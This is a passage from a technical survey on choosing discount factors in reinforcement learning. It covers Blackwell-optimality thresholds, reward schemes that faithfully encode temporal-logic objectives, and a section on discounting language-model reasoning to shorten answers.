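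They define the Blackwell discount factor as the smallest threshold above which every optimal policy is also Blackwell-optimal. It can be higher than the threshold above which one particular Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal, and they write that earlier work often confused the two. In their example, an agent chooses once among three actions, with values

$$1, \qquad 6\gamma - 8\gamma^2, \qquad \tfrac{8}{3}\gamma - \tfrac{16}{9}\gamma^2.$$

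The first action is the only Blackwell-optimal one, and it is optimal for every $\gamma$ from 1/2 upwards. But at $\gamma = 3/4$ the third action is also worth 1, so an agent that solves the problem at 3/4 may choose it. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 3/4.

Below the Blackwell discount factor, a higher $\gamma$ isn't always better. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that the optimal choice between two policies can alternate any number of times as $\gamma$ rises. This can happen even with a single reward for delivery. Suppose that one road always leads to the customer, in 1 step with probability 0.1 and in 100 steps otherwise, while another takes 5 steps and succeeds with probability 0.9. Their values are

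$$0.1\gamma + 0.9\gamma^{100} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9\gamma^5.$$

Below $\gamma \approx 0.577$, the agent takes the reliable road because the small chance of arriving at once outweighs everything else. Between 0.577 and about 0.9988 it takes the unreliable road, and above that it takes the reliable one again. A designer who raised $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.99 to make the agent more patient would make it switch from the right road to the wrong one.

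Blackwell optimality also can't fix an unfaithful reward. With a reward of 1 for every visit, the Blackwell-optimal policy in *riskReward* is to take the gamble.

### How close to 1 is close enough

If the designer knows the number of states $n$ and a limit on how finely the transition probabilities are divided, it is possible to calculate a $\gamma$ that is certainly high enough. Hahn and colleagues quote one such result. If every probability is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are at most $M$, the threshold is no higher than

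$$1-\frac{1}{(n!)^2\,2^{2n+3}\,M^{2n^2}}.$$

For three states and probabilities in tenths, the denominator is $36 \times 512 \times 10^{18}$, or about $1.8 \times 10^{22}$, so the bound lies about $5 \times 10^{-23}$ below 1. Standard 64-bit floating point can't represent a number that close to 1, because its largest value below 1 is about $10^{-16}$ away, so a computer using it would round the discount factor to exactly 1.

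Later work has lowered the bound considerably. *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz, 2025) improved on earlier results for MDPs and two-player games. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) improved on those. The table applies each bound to an example with three states, probabilities that are multiples of 0.1, and rewards of −1, 0 or 1.

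| Bound | Distance below 1 that is certainly small enough | Effective horizon in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Formula quoted by Hahn and colleagues | $5 \times 10^{-23}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Grand-Clément and Petrik | $4 \times 10^{-52}$ | $2 \times 10^{51}$ |
| Gaubert and colleagues | $1 \times 10^{-8}$ | 96 million |
| Allamigeon and colleagues | $4 \times 10^{-4}$ | 2,400 |

The proofs look for the last crossing of two value functions as a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients. Allamigeon and colleagues write the polynomial in the interest rate $\rho = (1-\gamma)/\gamma$, which is 0 when $\gamma = 1$. By a classical result of Cauchy, a positive root of such a polynomial can't be smaller than $1/(2H)$, where $H$ is its largest coefficient in absolute value. The bound therefore improves if the coefficients are smaller. Earlier proofs compared all pairs of policies, but Allamigeon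 and colleagues show that it is enough to compare policies that differ in a single state, which gives polynomials of lower degree with much smaller coefficients. With rewards between $-W$ and $W$ and common denominator $M$, their result is

$$\rho \ge \frac{1}{4\,W M^{n-1}\binom{n+1}{\lfloor (n+1)/2\rfloor}}$$

at the threshold. For the three-state case this is $1/2400$, so any $\gamma$ above about 0.9996 is enough.

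The factor $M^{n-1}$ can't be removed, because some environments require a $\gamma$ that high. In an example from Allamigeon and colleagues, an agent can rest and get no reward, or take an action that gives a reward of 1. The action leads to a disaster only if $n-1$ unlikely events happen in a row, each with probability $1/M$, but after the disaster the agent gets a reward of $-1$ on every step forever. If the agent keeps taking the action, the disaster will happen eventually, so a sufficiently patient agent rests. With three states and $M = 10$, it rests only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.990. With 13 states and the same $M$, $\gamma$ has to be within about $10^{-12}$ of 1.

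Ordinary environments can allow $\gamma$ to be much further from 1. The original courier also has 13 states and probabilities in tenths, so the general bound would put $\gamma$ within $7 \times 10^{-17}$ of 1. But the robot has only one real choice, between options with values proportional to $0.9\gamma^2$ and $\gamma^{10}$, and it chooses the long road whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 0.987. Hahn and colleagues, who used $\gamma = 0.99999$ for their benchmarks, report very similar results with lower $\gamma$.

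The structure of the environment can also lower the discount factor needed. Gaubert and colleagues cite discount factors that are high enough for an optimal policy to maximise the average reward, a weaker requirement than Blackwell optimality. In a deterministic environment with $n$ states and whole-number rewards up to $W$, $1-1/(8Wn^3)$ is enough, which is about 0.99994 for 13 states and $W = 1$. If the agent always returns to a particular state within a bounded time $N$, $1-1/N$ is enough. A patrol robot that always returns to its charger within 100 steps could therefore use 0.99, but in a world with a ravine the agent's return isn't guaranteed.

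### The cost of a long horizon

Learning takes much more work when $\gamma$ is very high. Gaubert and colleagues estimate that the work needed grows roughly as $1/(1-\gamma)$ for planning in a known environment and as $1/(1-\gamma)^3$ for learning in an unknown one. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.9999 thus multiplies the first by 100 and the second by a million. These are theoretical guarantees, and a particular task may need much less, but the increase is consistent with the weaker contraction as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

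As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the differences that the agent has to detect also become small compared with the values themselves. If the robot waits one step before setting off, it loses a fraction $1-\gamma$ of the value of its trip, which is a tenth at $\gamma = 0.9$ and one part in 100,000 at $\gamma = 0.99999$. An exact table of values can record the smaller difference, but a neural network that estimates values to within 1% can't reliably do so, and the agent may then choose between waiting and leaving almost at random. Kazemi and colleagues describe this as a lack of resolution that appears when the gaps between actions collapse over long planning horizons.

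Abhishek Naik and colleagues argue that discounting is incompatible with function approximation in tasks that never end. When a table stores a separate choice for each state, one policy can be best from every state at once. If a small network can represent only some policies, one of them may be better from the depot and another from the customer's door. The discounted values then don't determine which policy is better overall unless the designer also decides how much each state should count.

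Another problem is that Q-learning tends to overestimate values because it relies on the highest of several noisy estimates. Discounting shrinks these errors as they pass from one step to the next, but very slowly at $\gamma = 0.99999$. In the experiments by Hahn and colleagues, Q-learning overestimated the value of the initial state by a factor of up to about 3.5 when the agent received 1 for every accepting transition and each such transition had a small probability of ending the run.

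### When delay costs nothing

At $\gamma = 1$ the agent no longer prefers a fast, risky road, but it also has no reason to leave the depot at any particular step. If the long road always leads to delivery, setting off now and setting off a step later are both worth 1. Waiting and setting off are therefore both optimal at every step, but a robot that always waits never delivers. With any $\gamma < 1$, waiting lowers the discounted reward, so the robot sets off at once.

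Hahn and colleagues give an example in which Q-learning favors waiting. In state 0, action $b$ leads back to state 0 and gives no reward. Action $a$ reaches the target, which gives a reward of 1, with probability 1/2, but it can also lead to a dead end, so the true value of state 0 is below 3/4. All estimates start at 0, the learning rate is 1/2 and $\gamma = 1$.

Suppose that the agent tries $a$ in $n$ episodes and happens to reach the target every time. Its estimate for $a$ rises to $1-1/2^n$. If it then takes $b$ another $m$ times, the estimate for $b$ rises to

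$$\left(1-\frac{1}{2^m}\right)\left(1-\frac{1}{2^n}\right),$$

which is 0.938 for $n = m = 5$. Later failures can lower the estimate for $a$, but the estimate for $b$ can never fall, because each update moves it towards the higher of the two estimates, which is at least as high as its own. Once the estimate for $a$ has dropped below 0.938, the agent regards $b$ as the better action. Apart from occasional exploratory moves, it then goes round the loop forever and earns nothing.

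With discounting, each turn of the loop reduces the inflated estimate. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the estimate takes about 45 turns to fall from 0.938 to 0.75, but at $\gamma = 0.99999$ it takes about 45,000. A discount factor just below 1 is therefore correct in theory but can still keep the agent in the loop for a long time.

Hahn and colleagues use Blackwell optimality to justify such a discount factor. If the expected total reward is finite under every policy, every Blackwell-optimal policy also maximises the undiscounted total reward. They add that Q-learning approaches the right values if the learning rate tends to 0 before $\gamma$ tends to 1, but not if the limits are taken in the reverse order.

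### Reasons to choose a lower discount factor

Some designers want speed. A courier that delivers a hot meal should prefer the shorter road if the risk is small enough, and $\gamma$ is a simple way to specify how much risk to accept for a given saving in time. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that $\gamma$ can also control the variance of an algorithm's estimates. When an agent judges an action by everything that happens afterwards, distant events mostly add noise, and a lower $\gamma$ gives that noise less weight.

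A lower $\gamma$ can also protect an agent from errors in its model of the environment, as Nan Jiang and colleagues argued in 2015. Suppose a short road takes 5 steps and is known to succeed with probability 0.8. A long road takes 20 steps and has a 2% chance of failure at each one, so it succeeds with probability 0.668 and the short road is better. But the agent has driven the long road only twice. With probability 0.45, both trips went well, and a simple estimate of the failure rate is then zero.

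Without discounting, this agent compares an estimated 1 with 0.8 and takes the long road. At $\gamma = 0.98$ it compares 0.668 with 0.723 and takes the short road, which makes delivery more reliable. The discount of 2% per step happens to match the hazard missing from the model, but any $\gamma$ below about 0.985 would correct the choice. More generally, a prediction about step 20 depends on 20 estimated transitions, and their errors can accumulate. If the long road really is safe, however, the same discount factor causes a mistake that further trips along the road won't correct. A designer who lowers $\gamma$ to compensate for model errors should therefore raise it again as the model improves.

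### Discounting a language model's reasoning

Language models that solve mathematical problems usually write out their reasoning before they answer. Training them with a reward for correct answers can make this reasoning long and compute-intensive. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) discounts the reward to shorten the reasoning. Each token, a word or part of a word, is one step, and a verifier gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. Answers are limited to $H$ tokens, so the goal has a deadline and is formally a safety property, but the trade-off between speed and success is the same as for the courier.

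Their theory concerns discount factors close to 1. Let $p$ be the probability of a correct answer, $L$ the average length of a correct answer in tokens, and $\varepsilon = 1-\gamma$. The expected discounted reward is

$$p\,\bigl[1-\varepsilon(L-1)\bigr] + r, \qquad |r| \le \tfrac{1}{2}(H-1)(H-2)\,\varepsilon^2.$$

As $\varepsilon$ tends to 0, every term except the success probability $p$ vanishes, so a policy with a higher $p$ scores higher once $\varepsilon$ is small enough. If two policies have the same $p$, the next term gives the higher score to the one whose successful answers are shorter on average. Ayoub and colleagues conclude that every Blackwell-optimal policy maximises the success probability and, among the policies that do so, minimises the average length of successful answers. They prove that such a policy exists in any finite class of policies, including the deterministic ones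 that result when a trained model always outputs its most likely next token.

How close $\gamma$ must be to 1 depends on the policies available. Suppose one policy answers 90% of questions correctly using 400 tokens each, and another answers 89% correctly using 300. The first has the higher value at $\gamma = 0.9999$ (0.865 against 0.864), but the second has the higher value at $\gamma = 0.999$ (0.660 against 0.604). The bound on $r$ is too loose to settle such a case, because with a limit of 2,048 tokens it is about 0.02 at $\gamma = 0.9999$, twice the difference in accuracy.

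In their experiments, Ayoub and colleagues discounted only the reward for correctness, and only by the number of reasoning tokens. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, because the model sometimes left out formatting that the verifier required or dropped zeros from long numbers. They also used a penalty to keep the model close to a recent copy of itself, since it might otherwise learn to stop early and lose the ability to reason. Where necessary, they generated more answers in the discounted runs so that training with and without discounting used comparable amounts of text.

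Ayoub and colleagues trained two smaller models on GSM8K and on a harder set called MATH, and two larger ones on another collection of problems. They compared each model with a version trained without discounting:

| Model | Test | Accuracy without discounting | Accuracy with discounting | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.06% | 91.07% | −22% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.80% | 64.55% | −22% |
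| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.87% | 81.07% | −13% |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.48% | 24.75% | −22% |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.00% | 61.00% | −37% |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.00% | 19.33% | −37% |
| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.46% | 29.85% | −43% |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.91% | 35.67% | −33% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.00% | 59.50% | −21% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.00% | 10.67% | −22% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Minerva | 27.21% | 27.43% | −16% |
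| Qwen2.5 14B | Olympiad | 35.13% | 34.76% | −14% |

Answers became shorter in all twelve comparisons, while accuracy fell in only three, by at most 1.24 points. This fits the prediction that success comes first and length breaks ties. But the way Ayoub and colleagues chose $\gamma$ favours that outcome. They tried several values, kept those that gave training accuracy at least as high as without discounting, and reported the one that gave the shortest answers. The similar accuracy on test questions is still informative, because they didn't use those questions to choose $\gamma$.

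The large gains on AMC 2023 don't follow from the theorem. A policy that is optimal without discounting has the highest success probability in its class, so no discounted policy in that class can beat it on the questions it was optimised for. The gains may have arisen because the undiscounted models didn't reach their optimum, or because shorter reasoning carries over better to new problems, a possibility that Ayoub and colleagues leave open.

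They also varied $\gamma$ for a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, on GSM8K. Lower values reliably shortened its answers but could also reduce its accuracy. To find a suitable value for a new model, they recommend lowering $\gamma$ until training accuracy starts to fall below the level reached without discounting. To do the same, the designer of a courier robot would first have to train it without discounting and measure how often it delivers.

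## Discounting progress instead of time

Ordinary discounting lowers the weight of future reward at every step, even while the robot is driving between visits. A designer can instead discount only when the product MDP takes an accepting transition. For a courier with a regular round, a reward after the tenth visit then has the same weight whether the ten visits took an hour or a year.

### A coin toss at every accepting transition

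Hahn and colleagues introduced the construction behind this idea in 2018. They choose a number $\zeta$ between 0 and 1 and add a new target state $t$ to the product MDP. Every accepting transition now leads to $t$ with probability $1-\zeta$, and they multiply the probabilities of its original destinations by $\zeta$. The agent tries to maximise its probability of reaching $t$.

In effect, the robot tosses a biased coin at every accepting transition, and the run ends in success when the coin first comes up heads. At $\zeta = 0.99$, the chance of heads is one in a hundred. A robot that keeps taking accepting transitions will get heads eventually with probability 1, however long it takes between tosses. Let $N$ be the number of accepting transitions that a run would take in the original product. Then

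$$P_\pi(\text{reach } t) = P_\pi(N=\infty) + \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} P_\pi(N=n)\,(1-\zeta^n).$$

The first term is the satisfaction probability, and the sum is the chance of getting heads on a run that fails later. This value is therefore always at least the satisfaction probability, whereas $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]$ was always at most that probability. Since $1-\zeta^n \le n(1-\zeta)$, the error shrinks to 0 as $\zeta$ approaches 1.

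Hahn and colleagues prove that this makes the translation faithful for every $\zeta$ above some threshold. It is enough to compare positional policies, of which a finite MDP has finitely many. Let $\delta$ be the gap between the highest satisfaction probability and the next-highest, and let $f_{\max}$ be the largest expected number of accepting transitions that any of these policies takes before its run settles for good. Choose $\zeta$ so that

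$$(1-\zeta)\,f_{\max} < \delta.$$

A suboptimal policy's probability of reaching $t$ then exceeds its satisfaction probability by less than $\delta$, so its probability of reaching $t$ is below the highest satisfaction probability. An optimal policy reaches $t$ with at least the highest satisfaction probability, so it is more likely to reach $t$ than any suboptimal policy. If some policy satisfies the objective with probability 1, any $\zeta$ is high enough, because a policy that can fail always has some chance of missing $t$.

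For the single delivery $\mathsf{F}d$, the translation is exact. The automaton takes no accepting transitions before the delivery and infinitely many after it, so the sum is 1 if the robot delivers and 0 if it never does. The icy slope is therefore worth 1 and the rotten plank 0.1, however slowly the robot crosses the slope and whatever the value of $\zeta$. The impossibility theorem of Alur and colleagues doesn't apply, because it concerns reward discounted at every step.

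An agent that loses nothing by waiting may still never set off. *Mungojerrie* handles this by choosing at random among all actions with the highest estimated value. If waiting and leaving are tied for the highest value, a robot will eventually leave with probability 1.

### Paying earlier without changing the preferences

The agent receives its only reward at the end of a run, when it reaches the target state. A successful run takes an average of 100 accepting transitions to get there at $\zeta = 0.99$, and 10,000 at $\zeta = 0.9999$. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) derive two equivalent schemes that give rewards earlier in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*.

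The total-reward scheme keeps the coin but pays 1 for every accepting transition, including the one that ends the run. Each of these transitions has the same chance $1-\zeta$ of leading to $t$, and a run can reach $t$ only once. The probability of reaching $t$ is therefore $1-\zeta$ times the expected number of accepting transitions:

$$P_\pi(\text{reach } t) = (1-\zeta)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{total reward}].$$

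The two values differ only by a constant factor, so they rank all policies in the same order.

The biased discount removes the coin and the target state. An accepting transition with $i$ others before it pays $\zeta^i$, which is the probability that the coin would have let the run get that far. The expected reward is thus the same as before. A run with $n$ accepting transitions earns

$$1+\zeta+\cdots+\zeta^{n-1} = \frac{1-\zeta^n}{1-\zeta},$$

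and a run with infinitely many earns $1/(1-\zeta)$. Hahn and colleagues summarise the rule as "discount whenever you have earned a reward". A learning algorithm need not count the transitions. It can pay 1 each time and multiply the value of the next state by $\zeta$ after an accepting transition.

In *riskReward*, where paying 1 per visit favours a gamble with a 90% chance of success, the biased discount gives

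$$V_{\text{risky}} = \frac{0.9}{1-\zeta}, \qquad V_{\text{safe}} = \frac{1}{1-\zeta}.$$

At $\zeta = 0.99$ the gamble has a value of 90 and the certain policy a value of 100, so the agent chooses the certain policy. The gamble's more frequent visits no longer raise its value.

The schemes differ in how noisy the rewards are. With total reward at $\zeta = 0.99$, a run that satisfies the objective earns 100 on average, but its length depends on the coin, so the standard deviation is 99.5. With the biased discount, every such run earns exactly 100. But the biased discount requires a learning algorithm that accepts different discounts for different transitions, while the coin works with any algorithm that can handle runs that end at random.

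### Many successes followed by failure

Because failed runs also earn something, an agent can still prefer a policy that violates the objective. Suppose one policy takes $n$ accepting transitions and then always fails, while another satisfies the objective with probability $p$ and otherwise takes no accepting transitions. The first has a value of $(1-\zeta^n)/(1-\zeta)$ and the second $p/(1-\zeta)$. The agent chooses correctly only if

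$$\zeta > (1-p)^{1/n}.$$

| Accepting transitions before failure | $\zeta$ needed if $p = 0.5$ | $\zeta$ needed if $p = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.933 | 0.9895 |
| 100 | 0.9931 | 0.99895 |
| 1,000 | 0.99931 | 0.999895 |

The condition in the proof is slightly stricter than necessary. With $f_{\max} = 10$ and $\delta = 0.5$, it requires $\zeta$ above 0.95, although 0.933 is enough.

When $p = 1$, any $\zeta$ works in theory, but a learner may not be able to tell a right choice from a wrong one if their values are too close. Hahn and colleagues tested this on *deferred*, where one chain of states has finitely many accepting transitions and the other leads to accepting transitions that continue forever. If the first chain has 20 of them, its probability of reaching $t$ is $1-\zeta^{20}$. At $\zeta = 0.5$, this is about one millionth below the value of the correct chain. They trained agents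 for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps and averaged five experiments for each $\zeta$. At low values of $\zeta$, Q-learning gave both chains the same value, so *Mungojerrie* chose between them at random and the satisfaction probability was 0.5. As $\zeta$ rose, the satisfaction probability jumped to 1. The estimate for the wrong chain kept falling and reached its true satisfaction probability, 0, at $\zeta = 0.9999$.

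The biased discount doesn't help with safety goals. The automaton for $\mathsf{G}\neg h$, "never enter the ravine", takes an accepting transition at every safe step, so discounting progress is the same as discounting time. At $\zeta = 0.99$, the robot therefore makes the same mistake as before and stays on the crumbling ledge. It climbs only if $\zeta$ is above about 0.99989. If the ledge were ten times less likely to crumble at each step, $1-\zeta$ would have to be about ten times smaller. No single $\zeta$ works in every environment for objectives like this one, so the designer has to adjust it.

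### Two discount factors

With no discount between accepting transitions, Q-learning can get stuck at wrong estimates. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if all estimates in the target-state scheme start at 1, no update will lower them. They therefore discount at every step, by an amount that depends on whether the state is accepting. Their automaton marks states, rather than transitions, as accepting. An accepting state gives a reward of $1-\gamma_B$ and discounts what follows by $\gamma_B$. Any other state gives no reward and discounts what follows by $\gamma$, which is larger than $\gamma_B$ but still below 1.

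Suppose a policy visits an accepting state forever, with exactly $n$ other states between visits. Its value $v$ at an accepting state satisfies $v = 1-\gamma_B+\gamma_B\gamma^n v$, so

$$v = \frac{1-\gamma_B}{1-\gamma_B\gamma^n} \approx \frac{1}{1+n\,\dfrac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma_B}}$$

when both factors are close to 1. The satisfaction probability is 1, so the fraction in the denominator has to vanish. Bozkurt and colleagues accordingly make $\gamma_B$ depend on $\gamma$ in such a way that

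$$\lim_{\gamma\to 1}\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma_B} = 0.$$

For example, $\gamma_B = 1-\sqrt{1-\gamma}$ meets this condition. If the two factors were equal, the ratio would be 1 and $v$ would tend to $1/(n+1)$, the frequency of visits.

Under this condition, they prove that the value of every positional policy tends to its satisfaction probability. In the limit, discounting by $\gamma$ no longer undervalues slow successes, and discounting by $\gamma_B$ no longer overvalues runs that visit accepting states a few times before failing. Since there are finitely many positional policies, every optimal policy also maximises the satisfaction probability when $\gamma$ is above some threshold.

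Their experiments used $\gamma_B = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 0.99999$. With these values, a policy that always succeeds is worth 0.990 with 10 steps between visits, 0.910 with 100, and 0.504 with 1,000. In the last case, the agent would prefer a gamble with a 51% chance of visiting at every step and a 49% chance of never visiting.

In one of their case studies, a robot on a grid faces the courier's dilemma. It moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. It has to reach one of several safe cells, where it can stay forever, without ever entering an unsafe cell. The shortest route enters an unsafe cell with probability 0.2. After 100,000 training episodes, the robot had learned a longer route that reaches a safe cell with probability 1. At $\gamma = 0.99999$, it would accept a 20% chance of failure only if that saved more than 22,000 steps. At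 $\gamma = 0.99$, saving 23 steps would be enough.

### How ordinary discounting brings urgency back

If an algorithm with an ordinary discount factor $\gamma$ learns from biased rewards, it discounts by $\zeta\gamma$ at accepting transitions and by $\gamma$ at all others. Hahn and colleagues note that this is the two-discount scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues with $\gamma_B = \zeta\gamma$, but they prefer to keep the two factors separate, using $\zeta$ to make the reward faithful and $\gamma$ only to provide the contraction that the learning algorithm needs.

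But $\gamma$ also makes delay costly again. In *riskReward*, counting time from the first possible reward as before, the values become

$$V_{\text{risky}} = \frac{0.9}{1-\zeta\gamma}, \qquad V_{\text{safe}} = \frac{1}{1-\zeta\gamma^2},$$

because the safe policy has an ordinary step between its accepting transitions. The table gives the value of the risky policy, then that of the safe one.

| | $\gamma = 0.99$ | $\gamma = 0.999$ | $\gamma = 0.99999$ |
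|---|---|---|---|
| $\zeta = 0.99$ | 45.2 against 33.7 | 81.9 against 83.5 | 89.9 against 99.8 |
| $\zeta = 0.9999$ | 89.1 against 50.0 | 818 against 476 | 8,182 against 8,333 |

At $\gamma = 0.999$, raising $\zeta$ from 0.99 to 0.9999 makes the agent choose the wrong policy instead of the safe one. The safe policy is preferred only if $1-\gamma$ is less than about an eighth of $1-\zeta$. If the safe policy made an accepting transition only every tenth step, $1-\gamma$ would have to be less than about an eightieth of $1-\zeta$. A designer who raises $\zeta$ to make temporary successes count for less must therefore raise $\gamma$ as well.

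The order of limits therefore matters. If $\gamma$ tends to 1 first, with $\zeta$ fixed, the result is the biased values, and letting $\zeta$ then tend to 1 makes the choice faithful. If $\zeta$ tends to 1 first, with $\gamma$ fixed, the biased discount disappears. This leaves a reward of 1 per visit with ordinary discounting, which favours the gamble however close $\gamma$ later comes to 1. The condition of Bozkurt and colleagues lets both factors approach 1 together, provided that $\gamma$ does so faster.

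For a single delivery, $\zeta$ does not affect the urgency. The robot takes no accepting transitions until the package arrives, so only $\gamma$ applies before then. The value is $\gamma^T$ times a constant, so the robot accepts the same risk as under ordinary discounting. At $\gamma = 0.99999$, it accepts a 0.015% probability of failure to save 15 steps.

### The 2020 comparison

Hahn and colleagues used 207,900 training runs at $\gamma = 0.99999$ to test the simple reward of 1 per accepting transition, along with the target state, the total reward and the biased discount. The runs covered eleven benchmarks, and the largest product MDP had 462 states.

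For each scheme, Hahn and colleagues selected the fastest setting whose value estimates were close to the maximum. A model checker then tested whether the resulting policies came within 1% of the best satisfaction probability. The table shows how often the selected setting failed this test, and the training time on three benchmarks for the fastest setting that passed.

| Scheme | Failures on 11 benchmarks | *grid5x5* | *windyStoch* | *frozenLarge* |
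|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target state | 6 | 1.56 s | 52.28 s | 0.94 s |
| Total reward | 7 | 7.34 s | 56.57 s | 8.98 s |
| Biased discount | 2 | 0.46 s | 4.28 s | 2.08 s |
| Simple reward | 0 | 20.69 s | 67.55 s | 25.34 s |

Hahn and colleagues conclude that the target state and the biased discount perform similarly. They think the biased discount had fewer failures because its rewards were less variable. Total reward did badly because Q-learning overestimated its values, so the selection rule favoured the settings with the worst overestimates. They suggest that double Q-learning might help, since it tends to underestimate values, but they don't know whether other learning algorithms have the same problem.

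The simple reward never failed the test, although it is the only unfaithful scheme of the four. This is weak evidence in its favour, since it passed *riskReward*, the benchmark built to expose its flaw, because learning had not finished. It was also slower than the target state and the biased discount on every benchmark.

### Eventual discounting

Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, use the same principle under another name. The agent receives 1 in every accepting state, discounts by a factor below 1 there, and doesn't discount anywhere else. In the notation used here, that factor is $\zeta$. Their main addition is a bound on the loss at any given $\zeta$. If $\pi_\zeta$ maximises this reward, then

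$$\sup_\pi P_\pi(\varphi) - P_{\pi_\zeta}(\varphi) \;\le\; 2\log\!\left(\frac{1}{\zeta}\right)\sup_\pi O_\pi ,$$

where $O_\pi$ is the average number of accepting visits on the runs of $\pi$ that violate the objective. If no policy averages more than 10 such visits, the loss is at most 0.20 at $\zeta = 0.99$ and 0.002 at $\zeta = 0.9999$. The factor 2 is unnecessary, because the value, multiplied by $1-\zeta$, never falls below the satisfaction probability and can therefore err in only one direction.

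The bound is useful only if $O_\pi$ is limited. With infinitely many policies, there may be no limit on how many times a policy can succeed before it fails, so the bound can be infinite. Voloshin and colleagues describe such policies as indistinguishable from optimal ones "until the heat death of the universe". They add that a finite set of policies avoids the problem, and that a computer with finite precision can represent only finitely many. Even then, $O_\pi$ can be very large. If a ledge has a one-in-a-million chance of crumbling at each step, a robot that stays put takes a million safe steps on average. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, $\zeta$ would have to be within $5 \times 10^{-8}$ of 1.

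They suspect that this is unavoidable for general LTL objectives without strong assumptions about the environment. As a reasonable relaxation, they propose requiring the desired behaviour only for a long but finite time, which would turn the liveness goal into a safety property with a deadline.

Rewards can be rare when only accepting states give them, so Voloshin and colleagues also reuse each experience. They know the whole automaton, so they can compute how it would have moved from any other state during the same behaviour. For example, if a robot has to alternate between a yellow and a red zone, it can learn from a trip to the red zone as if it had already visited the yellow one. This sped up learning in all their test environments except a simplified driving simulator. In the environments with continuous states, they judged the final policies by their behaviour, because computing the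 probability that a policy satisfies the goal there is an open problem.

*LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (2024) uses eventual discounting for agents that must satisfy an LTL constraint while also pursuing another reward.

### What goes wrong without any discount between visits

Eventual discounting sets $\gamma$ to exactly 1 between accepting states. This removes the urgency but also the contraction. Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, show that the usual equations for the values can then have several solutions. Their example has a start and two states that the agent can never leave, one accepting and one not. With a reward of $1-\gamma_B$ per accepting visit, the equation for the accepting state is

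$$V = 1-\gamma_B+\gamma_B V,$$

which gives $V = 1$. The equation for the other state is $V = V$, which holds for any number. If a learning algorithm settles on 2 there, the agent goes to the dead end.

Xuan and colleagues prove that the solution is unique if $\gamma < 1$. At $\gamma = 1$, it is unique if the value is also required to be 0 in every state where the run is trapped in a closed set that contains no accepting states. They name several earlier works that allowed $\gamma = 1$, including work by Voloshin and colleagues and Shao and Kwiatkowska's *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (2023). The correction concerns how an algorithm computes the values. The expected reward is still well defined, and the argument that it approximates the satisfaction probability still holds.

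An agent that doesn't know the environment can't tell in advance which states need the value 0, but it could start with 0 everywhere. *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* (2024) examines this approach for a fixed policy and known transition probabilities. After $k$ rounds of exact updates, each estimate equals the expected reward from the first $k$ steps. Rewards are never negative, so the estimates rise towards the true values without exceeding them.

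Learning from samples lacks this protection. In the waiting loop that Hahn and colleagues describe, the estimates also started at 0 but still got stuck too high. A $\gamma$ slightly below 1 prevents this but adds a little urgency.

Later work has mostly refined the choice of parameters. Shao and Kwiatkowska give a more general reward and discounting mechanism, with improved results on how to choose its parameters, and check the learned policies with a model checker. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) also proves that maximising a generalised reward of this kind maximises the satisfaction probability, and allows any $\gamma$ up to and including 1. It describes guarantees for continuous states and actions as an open problem.

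## Average-reward translations

The limit-average reward, the long-run reward per step, has no discount factor. For a one-time goal it removes urgency completely. Suppose the courier receives 1 on every step that it starts at the customer's door. If it arrives after $T$ steps, its average over the first $t$ steps is $(t-T)/t$, which tends to 1 as $t$ grows, whether $T$ is 2 or two million. If it never arrives, the average is 0. The value of a policy $\pi$ is therefore

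$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}P_\pi(T\le i) = P_\pi(T<\infty).$$

The probability of having arrived by step $i$ rises towards the probability of ever arriving, and so does its running average. The short road past the ravine is therefore worth 0.9 and the long road is worth 1. The designer has no $\gamma$ to tune.

Averages over a finite period still favour speed. The robot crosses the icy slope with probability 0.001 at each step, while the rotten plank holds with probability 0.1. Over the first 100 steps, the slope averages 0.048 and the plank 0.099. The slope overtakes the plank after 215 steps, and after 100,000 steps its average is 0.99. If the robot crosses the slope with probability one in a million per step, the slope overtakes the plank only after about 215,000 steps. The impossibility theorem of Alur and colleagues doesn't extend to limit averages, because it relies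 on the fact that a long enough beginning of a run nearly determines the return, whereas no finite beginning affects a limit average.

### Visiting a petrol station exactly once

Because the limit average ignores finite stretches, a reward function without memory cannot express some goals. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous car that should visit a petrol station exactly once, to save time or petrol. The car is either on the road or at the station. On the road, action $a$ keeps it there and action $b$ takes it to the station, from which it returns to the road.

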